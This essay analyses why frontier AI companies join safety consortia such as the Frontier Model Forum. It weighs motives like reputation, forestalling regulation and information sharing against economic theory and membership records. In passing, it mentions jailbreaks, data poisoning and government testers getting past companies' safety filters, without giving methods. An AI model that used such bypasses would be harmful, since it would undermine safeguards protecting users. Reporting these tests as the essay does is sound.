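# Why frontier AI companies join safety consortia and what they get back

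## The bodies companies join and the motives proposed for joining

Frontier AI companies develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many belong to safety consortia, which are standing membership bodies that do some shared work and have a stated aim of making AI safer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), in July 2023. Companies also work with government agencies on ways to test AI, sign joint safety pledges, and send engineers to the committees that write technical standards. Membership requires money, staff time and working with rivals. Five motives could explain why companies join anyway: reputation, forestalling regulation, information, talent, and reducing the risks of AI. The benefits a company receives can differ from the ones it joined for.

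Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that legislators define it by the amount of computation that goes into a model. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) instead counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a company can trail the leaders by some months and still qualify. The FMF chose this broad definition to attract more contributors. Its founders had started with a stricter one. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of July 2023, reserved the term for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, so even a leading company would qualify only when it had something new.

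The main frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. These are the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which lists SpaceXAI under its old name, xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the nine but belong to the FMF, which admits firms that can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

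### Four kinds of body

The FMF is an industry forum funded by fees from its member firms, whose representatives make up the board that oversees its director. It works on best practices, safety research and information sharing, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The FMF says it does not lobby, though its members remain free to do so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body without government oversight, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

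Technology companies, campaign groups and universities founded the Partnership on AI together. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies, so companies cannot outvote the other directors. Companies fund it through unrestricted charitable contributions, and directors have no say over the findings of individual projects. The Partnership has nearly 100 partners, including media organisations, according to its *How We Work*.

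A company usually cannot join a technical standards group directly. The members of SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 individual experts. Companies take part through their own country's committee. The American committee's members have included Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the tractor maker John Deere and the National Security Agency, according to the list in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

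The last kind is a government institute's consortium. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and brought in more than 280 organisations. NIST (2024) listed Anthropic, Amazon and Apple as founding members alongside Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are also members, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Each member signs a research agreement with the agency. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. It still has a task group on chemical and biological security, but it is now less clearly a safety consortium. SC 42 was never purely a safety body, because it covers AI standards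 in general.

These differences limit which motives are plausible for joining each body. A company is unlikely to share its worst security flaws with 280 organisations, and its work on SC 42 will do little for its reputation outside the industry.

### Membership and pledges

A company can make a voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that no law compels, without joining a body, paying dues or attending meetings. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the best-known case, eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. Only six of the 16 were members of the FMF. The White House created no mechanism to monitor what the signatories did. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities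 at the White House, with no announced means of enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, groups the FMF and the 2023 pledges together as industry self-regulation. This grouping is reasonable when asking who enforces the rules, since no government enforces either, but it is less helpful for explaining why companies take part. Signing the pledges brings immediate publicity and little else, whereas FMF membership brings continuing contact with other firms at a continuing cost. Access to information therefore explains joining the FMF much better than it explains signing the pledges.

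Some companies may have joined the FMF partly because they had already promised something similar in the 2023 commitments. One of those commitments was to share information about risks with other companies and with governments, and Wang and colleagues checked whether each signatory had a "forum or mechanism" for doing so. The FMF, which its founders announced in the same month as the first signatures, could serve as that forum.

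### Five motives

A company may join to improve its reputation with customers, investors or the wider public. The Future of Life Institute relies on this motive when it publishes grades of companies to create "reputational pressure". The Partnership on AI also appeals to it by offering partners a chance to amplify their voice in debates on AI ethics. Reputation depends on what outsiders can see, so pursuing it can lead a company away from actual safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' research and incentives, gives the example of safety tests. A company gains from tests that let it claim credibly that its models are safe, but it may also prefer tests lax enough for its models to pass, whereas someone trying to find dangers would want harder ones.

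Forestalling regulation means acting voluntarily to prevent, delay or soften a law. This motive overlaps with reputation, since a good name among legislators helps, but the aim is to influence legislation rather than sales.

One motive is shaping regulation, where a company accepts that there will be rules and tries to influence their content. For example, the EU has already adopted its AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how a joint committee of the European standards organisations is writing standards to support it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following one of these standards is presumed to comply if the Commission finds that the standard reflects the law accurately and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An engineer on the committee can therefore affect what compliance will cost.

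The other is federal preemption, in which a US federal law overrides state laws. Duball notes that Congress has attempted this for AI. A company might support preemption because it wants one strict national rule instead of many state ones, or because it wants the state rules removed and not replaced. Only the second motive is much like forestalling. Preemption also differs from forestalling in that it needs an act of Congress, while companies try to forestall through their own conduct.

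Pledges can be hard to classify because one meant to last until a law takes effect can have nearly the same wording as one meant to take the place of a law. The 2023 pledge is of the first kind, since the companies that signed it said they would keep to their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Duball calls the 2026 Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, but the companies made it with a president who opposes such legislation.

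The most ordinary of the five motives is information. A company joins to learn what other members know, or to hear early where standards and officials are heading. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) as examples. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that outsiders know little about how the exchange works. A company would want such warnings even if it had no concern for the public, because its own products are at risk.

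The talent motive is to recruit and keep staff, especially researchers who want an employer that takes safety seriously. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observed that employees of technology companies had already shown how much they care about the social effects of what they build. Talent is listed separately from reputation, although it could be treated as reputation among staff, because a membership the public has never heard of might still matter to the few people a company most wants to hire.

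Reducing risk covers two motives that lead to similar conduct. A company may want to reduce the risk to the world, meaning harm to people whether or not they are its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because much of it falls on others. A company may also want to reduce the risk to its industry, and self-interest alone is enough reason to do so, because one firm's accident can bring lawsuits, public distrust or heavy regulation on all of them.

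Concern for the world and concern for the industry can diverge. Damage that builds up slowly, or that nobody can trace to a particular model, threatens the world but may not affect the industry, while an embarrassing incident that hurts no one can still harm the industry. Concern for the industry also overlaps with forestalling regulation, since both may aim to avoid a harsh law. But a company that fears for the industry tries to make an accident less likely, while one that wants to forestall regulation offers its voluntary efforts as a reason not to legislate.

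### Why companies' own accounts do not settle the question

In the 2023 announcement of the FMF, Brad Smith of Microsoft cited a responsibility to keep AI safe and under human control, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited coordinating best practices and sharing research. None of the four executives quoted mentioned reputation, recruitment or a wish to delay legislation. They may well have been sincere, but a company with any of the five motives would have published much the same text, so the announcement is weak evidence of the companies' motives. An admission that reflected badly on a company would be stronger evidence.

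A company's conduct can be better evidence of its motives, provided that different motives predict different conduct. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement that NIST introduced in 2026 allows consortium members to describe their participation publicly only in a fixed form of words. A company that stays on those terms gets little publicity for it, so reputation is a weaker explanation for staying. This reasoning does not apply to the same company's decision to join in 2024.

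Companies need not have a single motive for joining. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, called the purely profit-driven company an abstraction, because people who care about the effects of their products run such companies, invest in them and work for them. They still used the abstraction as a worst case, but warned that treating companies as if they cared only for profit can help to make it true. Motives can also differ within a company. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing and that the company ignored staff worries about security, months before the hack of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. In a company like that, researchers might value a consortium for its warnings about new attacks, while the policy team might value the standing it gives them in Washington. The company can join if enough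 of them support it, even if their reasons differ.

The benefits members receive also don't reliably show why they joined. FMF members now have an agreement to exchange information about threats, but they signed it some 20 months after the founders set up the body. The founders listed information sharing among their aims in 2023, so they may have joined hoping for it. They may equally have joined for their standing with governments and found the exchange useful later. A company can also join for a benefit that never arrives, and a list of what members received would omit that motive.

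### Selection effects and membership effects

Comparing members with outsiders raises a similar problem. If members behave more safely, joining may have changed their conduct (a membership effect), or they may already have been safer before they joined (a selection effect).

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The six members of the FMF scored highest, each with at least 60%, against an average of 53% for all 16. This doesn't show that the FMF makes its members more responsible, because companies that meet its entry conditions would probably have scored well without joining. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must already have processes for reviewing the safety of its models, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing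 risks. Two of the 30 indicators also concern a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so membership itself could raise a company's score even if it changed nothing else.

A company that was careful before it joined may have joined because it cares about risk or because it wanted credit for its good record, so selection does not show that members are insincere. Measuring the effect of membership would require comparing the same company before and after it joined, or comparing it with a similar company that stayed out. Scores from a single date are not enough for this. Wang and colleagues noted the same problem with the pledges and recommended that signatories report after six months on what they had done, partly to show whether signing had changed their behavior.

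## What economic theory predicts about joining

Economists who study voluntary programmes cannot observe motives directly either. They work out what a company with a given motive would do, then check whether companies do it. The simplest way to start is to treat membership as a sum. A company joins a safety consortium if

reputation + (fall in the chance of a costly law × cost of that law) + information + recruits + reduced risk > dues + constraints

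with every term in money. Dues include staff time as well as fees. Constraints are whatever a company must do, or stop doing, because it is a member.

A benefit belongs on the left only if the company would lose it by staying out. If the company would enjoy a milder law or a more trusted industry anyway, neither counts as a reason to join. The sum also lets us define a motive fairly exactly, as a benefit without which the company would stay out. Sometimes two benefits pass that test, and sometimes none does because the total exceeds the costs by more than any single benefit is worth.

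Innes and Sam (2008), writing about why firms cut pollution voluntarily, also list avoiding liability, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections as benefits. Liability fits under reduced risk and boycotts under reputation. Fewer inspections would be a separate benefit, but only where an agency inspects the company.

### Free riding

A milder law is a collective good, meaning that once someone in a group obtains it, nobody can withhold it from the others. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational members of a large group will not pay for such a good, even if they all want it and agree on how to get it. They keep their money because each member's contribution is too small for anyone to notice.

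Small groups are more likely to provide a collective good. In what Olson called a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost alone. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members for each to notice whether the others contribute. Olson thought theory could not settle whether an intermediate group would get the good. Frontier AI has around nine main companies, which is few enough for it to be either a privileged or an intermediate group.

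Suppose a law would cost each of five companies $400m. A joint body costs each of them $15m and makes the law 10 percentage points less likely, which is worth $40m to each company, so all five come out $25m ahead. But if one company stays out, the other four still make the law 8 points less likely. The company that stays out loses $8m of benefit but saves $15m, so it free rides. The other four can reason the same way. If each further departure reduces the effect by another two points, the body never forms, even though all five would be better off with it.

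The company would join, however, if the body would collapse without it, perhaps because legislators would not take an industry effort seriously with a leading firm missing. Staying out would then save the company $15m but lose it the full $40m. The law is equally costly to the company in both cases, and only the effect of its absence differs, so a company's refusal to join is poor evidence that it doesn't mind being regulated.

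The members can't easily create this pressure themselves. They might threaten to disband if anyone leaves, but the threat isn't believable because the four remaining members would still gain $17m each by carrying on. The risk of collapse therefore has to come from outside. But that risk also lets a company that everyone needs demand special terms. Olson made this point about agreements that require every firm to take part, where a single holdout may be able to claim most of the gain.

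The prediction changes again if some companies have more at stake than others. If the law would cost one of the five $800m, the body is worth $80m to that company, more than the $75m it costs to run. That company would pay the whole cost if it had to, and the others know it. Olson described "a surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small". He cited the political scientist V. O. Key's finding that in almost half of trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly 50% of the cost. If AI companies join mainly to forestall regulation, those with the most to lose should pay most of the cost, while smaller developers stay out and still benefit.

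Organisations can overcome free riding with what Olson called selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or punish those who don't. The American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals that doctors needed. Olson regarded its political power as a by-product of these services. Trade associations likewise offered members statistics, credit references on customers and technical research.

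In the example, a members-only benefit worth more than $7m would persuade the abstainer to join. Suppose that warnings about new attacks are worth $10m to it. Neither the warnings nor the $8m benefit of making a law less likely would justify the $15m cost alone, but together they do. Both are motives under the definition above, and it makes no sense to ask which is the real one.

The same arithmetic applies to the risk of an accident. Suppose the $400m is what a serious accident at one company would cost each of the five. A company that cares only about itself will free ride on the others' safety work, just as it did on their lobbying. A company that cared as much about the other four's losses as its own would value its two points at $40m and join. Counting harm to the public would give it even more reason to join. Olson expected his theory to be of little use for philanthropic organisations,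 and a company that acts for the sake of the world is closer to that kind of organisation.

### Preventing a law and shaping one

Free riding concerns who pays for voluntary action, but it doesn't explain why that action would stop a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains that political campaigns are expensive for the people who would benefit from regulation, so companies can deter a campaign by voluntarily giving those people part of what they want.

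Forestalling regulation need not be bad for the public. Suppose a law would provide safety that the public values at 100, and winning the law would cost campaigners 30. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 71, the law would add only 29, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The public gets 71 without a campaign, slightly more than the 70 it would have had from the law after paying for one, and the companies avoid providing the remaining 29.

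This depends on the companies continuing to provide the 71. If the cost of campaigning rose to 60, companies could cut their effort to 41 and still avoid legislation. If the cost fell to 10, they would have to offer more than 90. Voluntary effort should therefore rise and fall with the threat of a law. In data on toxic emissions, Maxwell and colleagues found that effort rose when the threat did. Campaigners who expect companies to backslide will want the law anyway, so a company that is serious about forestalling it has a reason to commit to audits or penalties it can't easily drop.

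Lyon, one of the same economists, later offered a different account of timing. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) considers agreements in which a government gives companies publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Such agreements may be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition has made a tax impossible. If so, pledges appear when a law is out of reach, whereas companies trying to forestall a law should pledge when one is close. President Trump opposes a federal law, so the Joint Commitment of September 2026 looks more like Lyon's case, though the companies may still have had state laws in mind.

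Some companies may want the law to pass. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a mandatory product standard can exclude competitors while costing the leading firm almost nothing. Unlike selling at a loss to drive rivals out, this doesn't require the leader to sacrifice short-run profit. The leader also gains even if the rivals survive, because a competitor with higher costs produces less and the leader can charge more.

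Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. A rule is sure to pay for the dominant firm if

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

ΔAC is the rise in the leader's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit, and σ is the leader's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' purchases and the small firms' output, respectively, respond to the price. The right-hand side is how far the price would rise if the leader kept its output the same. With a market share of 60% and both elasticities equal to 1, a rule that adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by about $2.86. The leader profits if its own cost per unit rises by less than $2.86. If customers can easily do without the product, the price hardly moves and the strategy fails.

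Frontier AI fits this model only roughly, because several leaders compete with one another. Much of the cost of safety testing is also incurred once per AI model and doesn't grow with use, so a testing rule would do less to raise small developers' prices and more to keep some of them out of the market, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman also allow for. Either way, the rule has to bind outsiders, which a consortium cannot do by itself. A company that wanted to disadvantage small developers would help a consortium write a standard and then ask governments to make it compulsory, which is close to the opposite of forestalling regulation.

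### Reputation, separate and shared

Membership can improve a company's reputation only if people think better of members than of outsiders. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat this reputational benefit as a club good, which members share and can deny to outsiders. They studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how a facility manages its effects on the environment. Setting up the required system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. In return, the facility could advertise its certificate.

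A company could make the same improvements without joining a club, but it can't get the club's brand on its own. Potoski and Prakash therefore judge a club by whether its members do more than they would have done without it. They found that certified facilities complied better with US air pollution law than they otherwise would have. Applied to AI, this test excludes safety work that a company would have done for its own products anyway.

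The brand had a narrow audience. Of the people interviewed, only one of the three plant managers described certification as a message to consumers, while all nine regulators recognised it as a sign of some commitment. This makes it hard to separate joining for reputation from joining to forestall regulation, since the people most likely to have heard of a technical body are the ones who might regulate its members.

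A club's brand loses value as more companies acquire it, and if every company belongs, membership distinguishes none of them. But a club with few members does little for the public. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes a tension in every club between attracting members and upholding standards. They found that among the voluntary environmental programmes governments run, those offering the greatest relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, partly because of how the programmes were designed. A consortium's small size therefore doesn't show that membership is worth little.

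Outsiders can learn about a company from its membership in a consortium if joining is a costly signal, meaning an act that reveals a hidden quality because it is a greater burden for those who lack it. The economist Michael Spence set out the conditions for such signals in 1973, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) applies them to industry bodies. Membership must be too burdensome for poor performers but worthwhile for good ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members follow the rules. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish companies individually, for instance by buying from one and not another.

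Suppose that being believed safe is worth $40 million to any company. Passing an audit costs a careful company $10 million and a careless one $60 million, because the careless one would have to rebuild much of its safety work. The careful company would gain $30 million from the audit and the careless one would lose $20 million, so only careful companies take it, and passing shows that a company is careful. If the audit is replaced with a membership that costs either company $10 million, both would gain $30 million from being believed safe, so both join and membership doesn't show which one is careful.

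Outsiders will eventually notice, but the membership may survive anyway. If half of all companies are careful and every company joins, outsiders will value a member at 20, the average of 40 and nothing, which is still more than the fee of 10. And if outsiders assume that any company that isn't a member is careless, no company will want to leave. Everyone then pays 10 for a membership that conveys no information. Raising the fee to 50 for everyone would not help, because it would keep out the careful companies as well. The audit works because it costs careful companies less than 40 and careless companies more than 40.

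A careless company can publish the risk guidelines that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) requires nearly as easily as a careful one, so the guidelines show how careful a company is only to the extent that somebody checks the work behind them.

If companies join a club to signal practices they already have, theory predicts a selection effect, meaning that members differed from non-members before joining. It predicts a membership effect, meaning that joining changes members' practices, when the club makes them build new management systems. A company that wants a better reputation could join in either case, so whether members changed their practices is weak evidence of whether reputation was their motive.

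Companies in an industry also share a reputation. Barnett and King compare it to a common pasture or fishery, which any one user can damage for everyone. People outside an industry often can't tell good firms from bad ones, so they blame all of them. When the US government couldn't establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up. Barnett and King also cite research finding that General Motors lost more market value when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did.

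They expect a major crisis to make this problem worse and to push companies into forming a joint body. The body could then help in two ways, each with a different effect on share prices. If it directs blame away from members by marking them out as safer, members should lose less than outsiders when another company has an accident. If it reassures people about its members, an accident at a member should do less harm to the rest of the industry. Their data on chemical companies supported the second explanation.

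A joint body can protect an industry without making its members safer. Barnett and King note that members can lobby together, agree on a message, or explain the hazards in advance so that an accident is less surprising. Any of these might satisfy a company worried about the industry's reputation, but they would not satisfy one worried about the accident itself.

Shared reputation and signalling also give companies opposite preferences about whom to admit. A company that wants to stand out will want careless rivals kept out, while one that fears being blamed for their accidents will want them inside, following the rules. The FMF's broad definition of "frontier" fits the fear of blame better, although a body that wants more fees or more information would also define the term broadly.

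### Sharing security information with competitors

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) examines why a company would tell its rivals about its own security weaknesses. It models two competing firms that first decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then set their prices. Shared information can leak and scare off customers, but sharing also makes the other firm's security cheaper and its customers more confident.

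Helping a rival can raise a firm's own profits. If the rival's product becomes more attractive, the rival can charge more, which allows the first firm to charge more too. This effect is strongest when the products are close substitutes and price competition is fierce, so Gal-Or and Ghose predict more information sharing in more competitive industries. They also predict that large firms will share more, because they gain the benefit on more sales. Sharing by one firm encourages the other to share, and if one commits first, both share more and earn more. This gives a large company a reason to found an information-sharing body rather than wait for someone else to.

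The firms never share everything, partly because the model assumes that leaks become very costly as the firms approach full sharing. They also share less than would be best for society, because neither firm counts the full benefit to its rival or to customers.

The result depends on sharing making customers more willing to buy. Without that effect, an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, which Gal-Or and Ghose discuss, predicts instead that firms will free ride, spending less on their own security when they receive information. Firms also have less incentive to share when security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers a rival's costs and lets it cut prices. AI companies have both one-off costs, such as investigating a new jailbreak, and costs that grow with use, such as running a filter on every user's request. The model therefore leaves open how much these companies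 should want to share.

Gal-Or and Ghose also warn that a firm might join an alliance and then withhold its own information, and that existing alliances had no well-designed incentives to prevent this. Leaks can drive members away too. In 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after accusing it of passing information about vulnerabilities to third parties. A company that joins for information should therefore care a lot about who the other members are and what the confidentiality rules are.

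### What each motive predicts

None of these models includes recruitment as a motive for joining. The signalling model comes closest, if researchers are the audience. Researchers can judge safety work better than most customers can, and they see a company from the inside once they join it, so membership without real safety work behind it should impress them less. Concern for the world also has no formal model here, so its row in the table below is based on what a company would do if it counted other people's losses as its own. Shaping regulation has a separate row because a company trying to shape regulation would act very differently from one trying to forestall it.

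| Motive | When companies join | Who joins | Sanctions for breaking rules | Publicity | Once the threat of law recedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | When customers or investors start to care about safety | Careful companies if entry is demanding, all kinds if it is easy | Useful if outsiders can see them | Prominent, with members named | Little change while customers and investors still care |
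| Forestalling regulation | When a law looks likely | Companies the law would cost most, or whose absence would sink the effort | Enough to satisfy legislators | Aimed at legislators | Less effort, weaker rules, departures |
| Shaping regulation | While officials are drafting rules | Leaders that can comply cheaply | Legal penalties that bind rivals too | Mostly technical advice to officials | Less reason to stay, or a push to revive the law |
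| Information | When attacks become more common | Large, close competitors with something to share | For leaks and for members that share nothing | Little | No change |
| Talent | When competition for researchers is intense | Companies hiring people who care about safety | Of little use, unless staff demand them | Aimed at researchers | No change |
| Reducing risk to the industry | After an accident or a near miss | As many as possible, including careless companies | Strict, especially for careless members | Reassurance about the whole industry | Some loosening, though an accident would still hurt sales |
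| Reducing risk to the world | When the danger grows, even if the public hasn't noticed | Companies that would take the same measures alone | Strict, including for the company itself | Only where it helps safety | No change |

Several of these predictions coincide. Public concern and the threat of legislation tend to rise together, so a burst of announcements at such a moment is consistent with companies protecting their reputations and with companies trying to forestall a law. Cases where only one of these pressures eases, such as when a bill dies but the public is still worried, are better for telling the two motives apart. An accident is less useful as evidence because it gives companies a reason to protect the industry's name and also makes a law more likely.

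A company might support binding rules because it wants to reduce risk to the world or because it wants to burden competitors. Its position on the details of the rules can help distinguish these motives. A company that cares about the danger has no reason to oppose an exemption for small developers whose models pose little risk, but the same exemption would remove most of the benefit for a company that wants to raise its rivals' costs.

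A consortium's lack of sanctions is consistent with several motives for joining, and it counts most against the idea that members are making a serious effort to reduce risk. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because antitrust law in many industries forbids a central body from controlling and punishing its members, as Barnett and King point out. Companies that wanted strict enforcement might have to ask a government for it.

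If a company stays in a consortium after the threat of a law has passed, that is evidence against its having joined to forestall the law. But a company that joined for information, talent or concern for the world would also be likely to stay, so staying does little to show which of these motives it had. The company may also have no current motive for staying. Olson cites the sociologist Max Weber's observation that an organisation can outlive its purpose because some official makes a living from it. For a company with billions in revenue, the dues may also be too small for anyone to bother cancelling.

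## What membership requires and what members have received

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and agree to contribute. To meet the safety requirement, it must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society. Its safety reviews must cover a model's whole life and be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

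A company can meet most of these conditions with documents. For instance, it needs a review process that can delay a release, but it doesn't need to have ever delayed one. The criteria mention no outside auditor, and the FMF's board members all work for the applicant's competitors. They may be well placed to judge whether the applicant's safety work is serious, but they also have reasons to admit a company that brings fees and information. The ability to build or run a frontier model is the hardest condition to fake, but it is better evidence of a company's money and skill than of its care about safety.

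Members must also commit to taking part in workshops and other activities, and to funding the FMF's work for at least three years. Many legislative fights are shorter than that, so membership is poorly suited to a company that wants to get past a single bill. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so if they made this commitment on joining, it runs until May 2027, and their membership at the end of 2026 is weak evidence that they still find the FMF useful.

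The FMF's published criteria contain no procedure for punishing or expelling a member, even one that weakens its safety work after joining. The FMF's bylaws may have one, as most non-profits' bylaws do, but a procedure that outsiders don't know about can't reassure them.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) notes that it is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues such as chambers of commerce. That category permits lobbying, so the FMF's rule against it is voluntary. The rule still lets the FMF talk to officials extensively. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five written responses to US government consultations, including one on the national AI Action Plan, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. US lobbying law generally doesn't count either as lobbying. Four of the five responses concern technical matters such as testing and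 the security of AI agents, which suits a company trying to shape rules better than one trying to prevent them.

### Benefits that outsiders also receive

Much of what the FMF produces is free to everyone. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as how to test a model for biological risks and what a company's safety framework should contain. A developer that has never paid a fee can read all of them, so access to them is not a reason to join.

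Members get to influence the FMF's advice. If the FMF describes a certain kind of test as good practice and regulators later adopt it, a member that already runs the test has less to change. But this advantage depends on governments or customers taking up the advice.

The AI Safety Fund also benefits people outside the membership by giving grants to outside researchers, which can matter a great deal to academic groups without a corporate sponsor. The four founding companies and several philanthropists started the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. It began its first round of grants in April 2024, and the FMF announced more grants for work on biological risks in June 2025 and new grantees that December.

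The sum is tiny for the companies. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, or about $9 million an hour. The whole initial fund, including the philanthropists' share, equals a little over an hour of that spending. Research and construction budgets are different, and members spend far more on their own safety teams than on the fund. Even so, a contribution this small is weak evidence of a company's motives, because it would be worth making for the publicity, the research or the good of the world.

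### Testing by governments

Each company that joined NIST's consortium signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot pay its private partner. In return for its own staff's time, a company takes part in joint projects and learns early how the agency intends to measure AI. Hundreds of other organisations learn this too, so it gives the company little advantage over competitors. The FMF joined as a founding member in February 2024, which gave its members a second way to participate.

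Having government experts test a model before release is worth more to a company, and it doesn't require joining the consortium. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a separate agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after their release. Both companies reported results in September 2025. OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in a product that operates a computer for the user, and that it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said government testers had found ways around the filters that block dangerous requests, and that it redesigned part of the system in response.

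These accounts are good evidence that companies received useful information from working with governments. They come from the companies themselves, and a flaw that a company has already fixed is good publicity, but they are specific. The companies also could not easily have bought this help elsewhere, because government testers can draw on knowledge of weapons and of hostile states' methods that private firms lack. The accounts are weaker evidence about consortia, because a company can get government testing without joining one.

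This cooperation has also become less clearly voluntary. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a 2026 executive order that asks developers to give the government a "voluntary" 30-day review before releasing a frontier model. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model as a precaution, but the government still imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model for 18 days. Companies therefore have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the testers whether or not they learn anything from them, although Anthropic's experience suggests that caution doesn't guarantee a company will avoid restrictions.

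### A seat on a standards committee

An engineer on a standards committee can read drafts long before publication, propose wording, and object to requirements that would be expensive to meet. Committees work by consensus, so a persistent objection can delay a standard even if it doesn't change the text. This influence matters most in Europe, because recognised standards there are linked to compliance with the AI Act.

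Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the joint European committee in January 2025. It found that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. The group argued that the industry was in effect writing its own rules. Defenders of the system can reply that most people who know how to test AI work for companies, and that national standards bodies, not companies, vote on the finished text.

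Both points are fair. The count shows that companies had access, but proving influence would require finding a clause that changed because a company asked for it. The count does suggest that companies think the seats are worth an engineer's time, most likely because they want to shape regulation and learn early what the rules will require.

### What FMF members tell one another

The clearest members-only benefit is the FMF's information-sharing agreement. Before the agreement, the FMF arranged for researchers at member firms to hear about findings other members were publishing, such as Anthropic's jailbreak discoveries and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. It then spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what members could share and what legal protection they needed. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing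 Agreement* reported that all the members had signed.

The agreement covers threats and capabilities of concern, as well as flaws in models and their safeguards. Information about threats includes attempts to break into or tamper with a model, who might be behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction. Sharing is voluntary, and only member firms receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participants.

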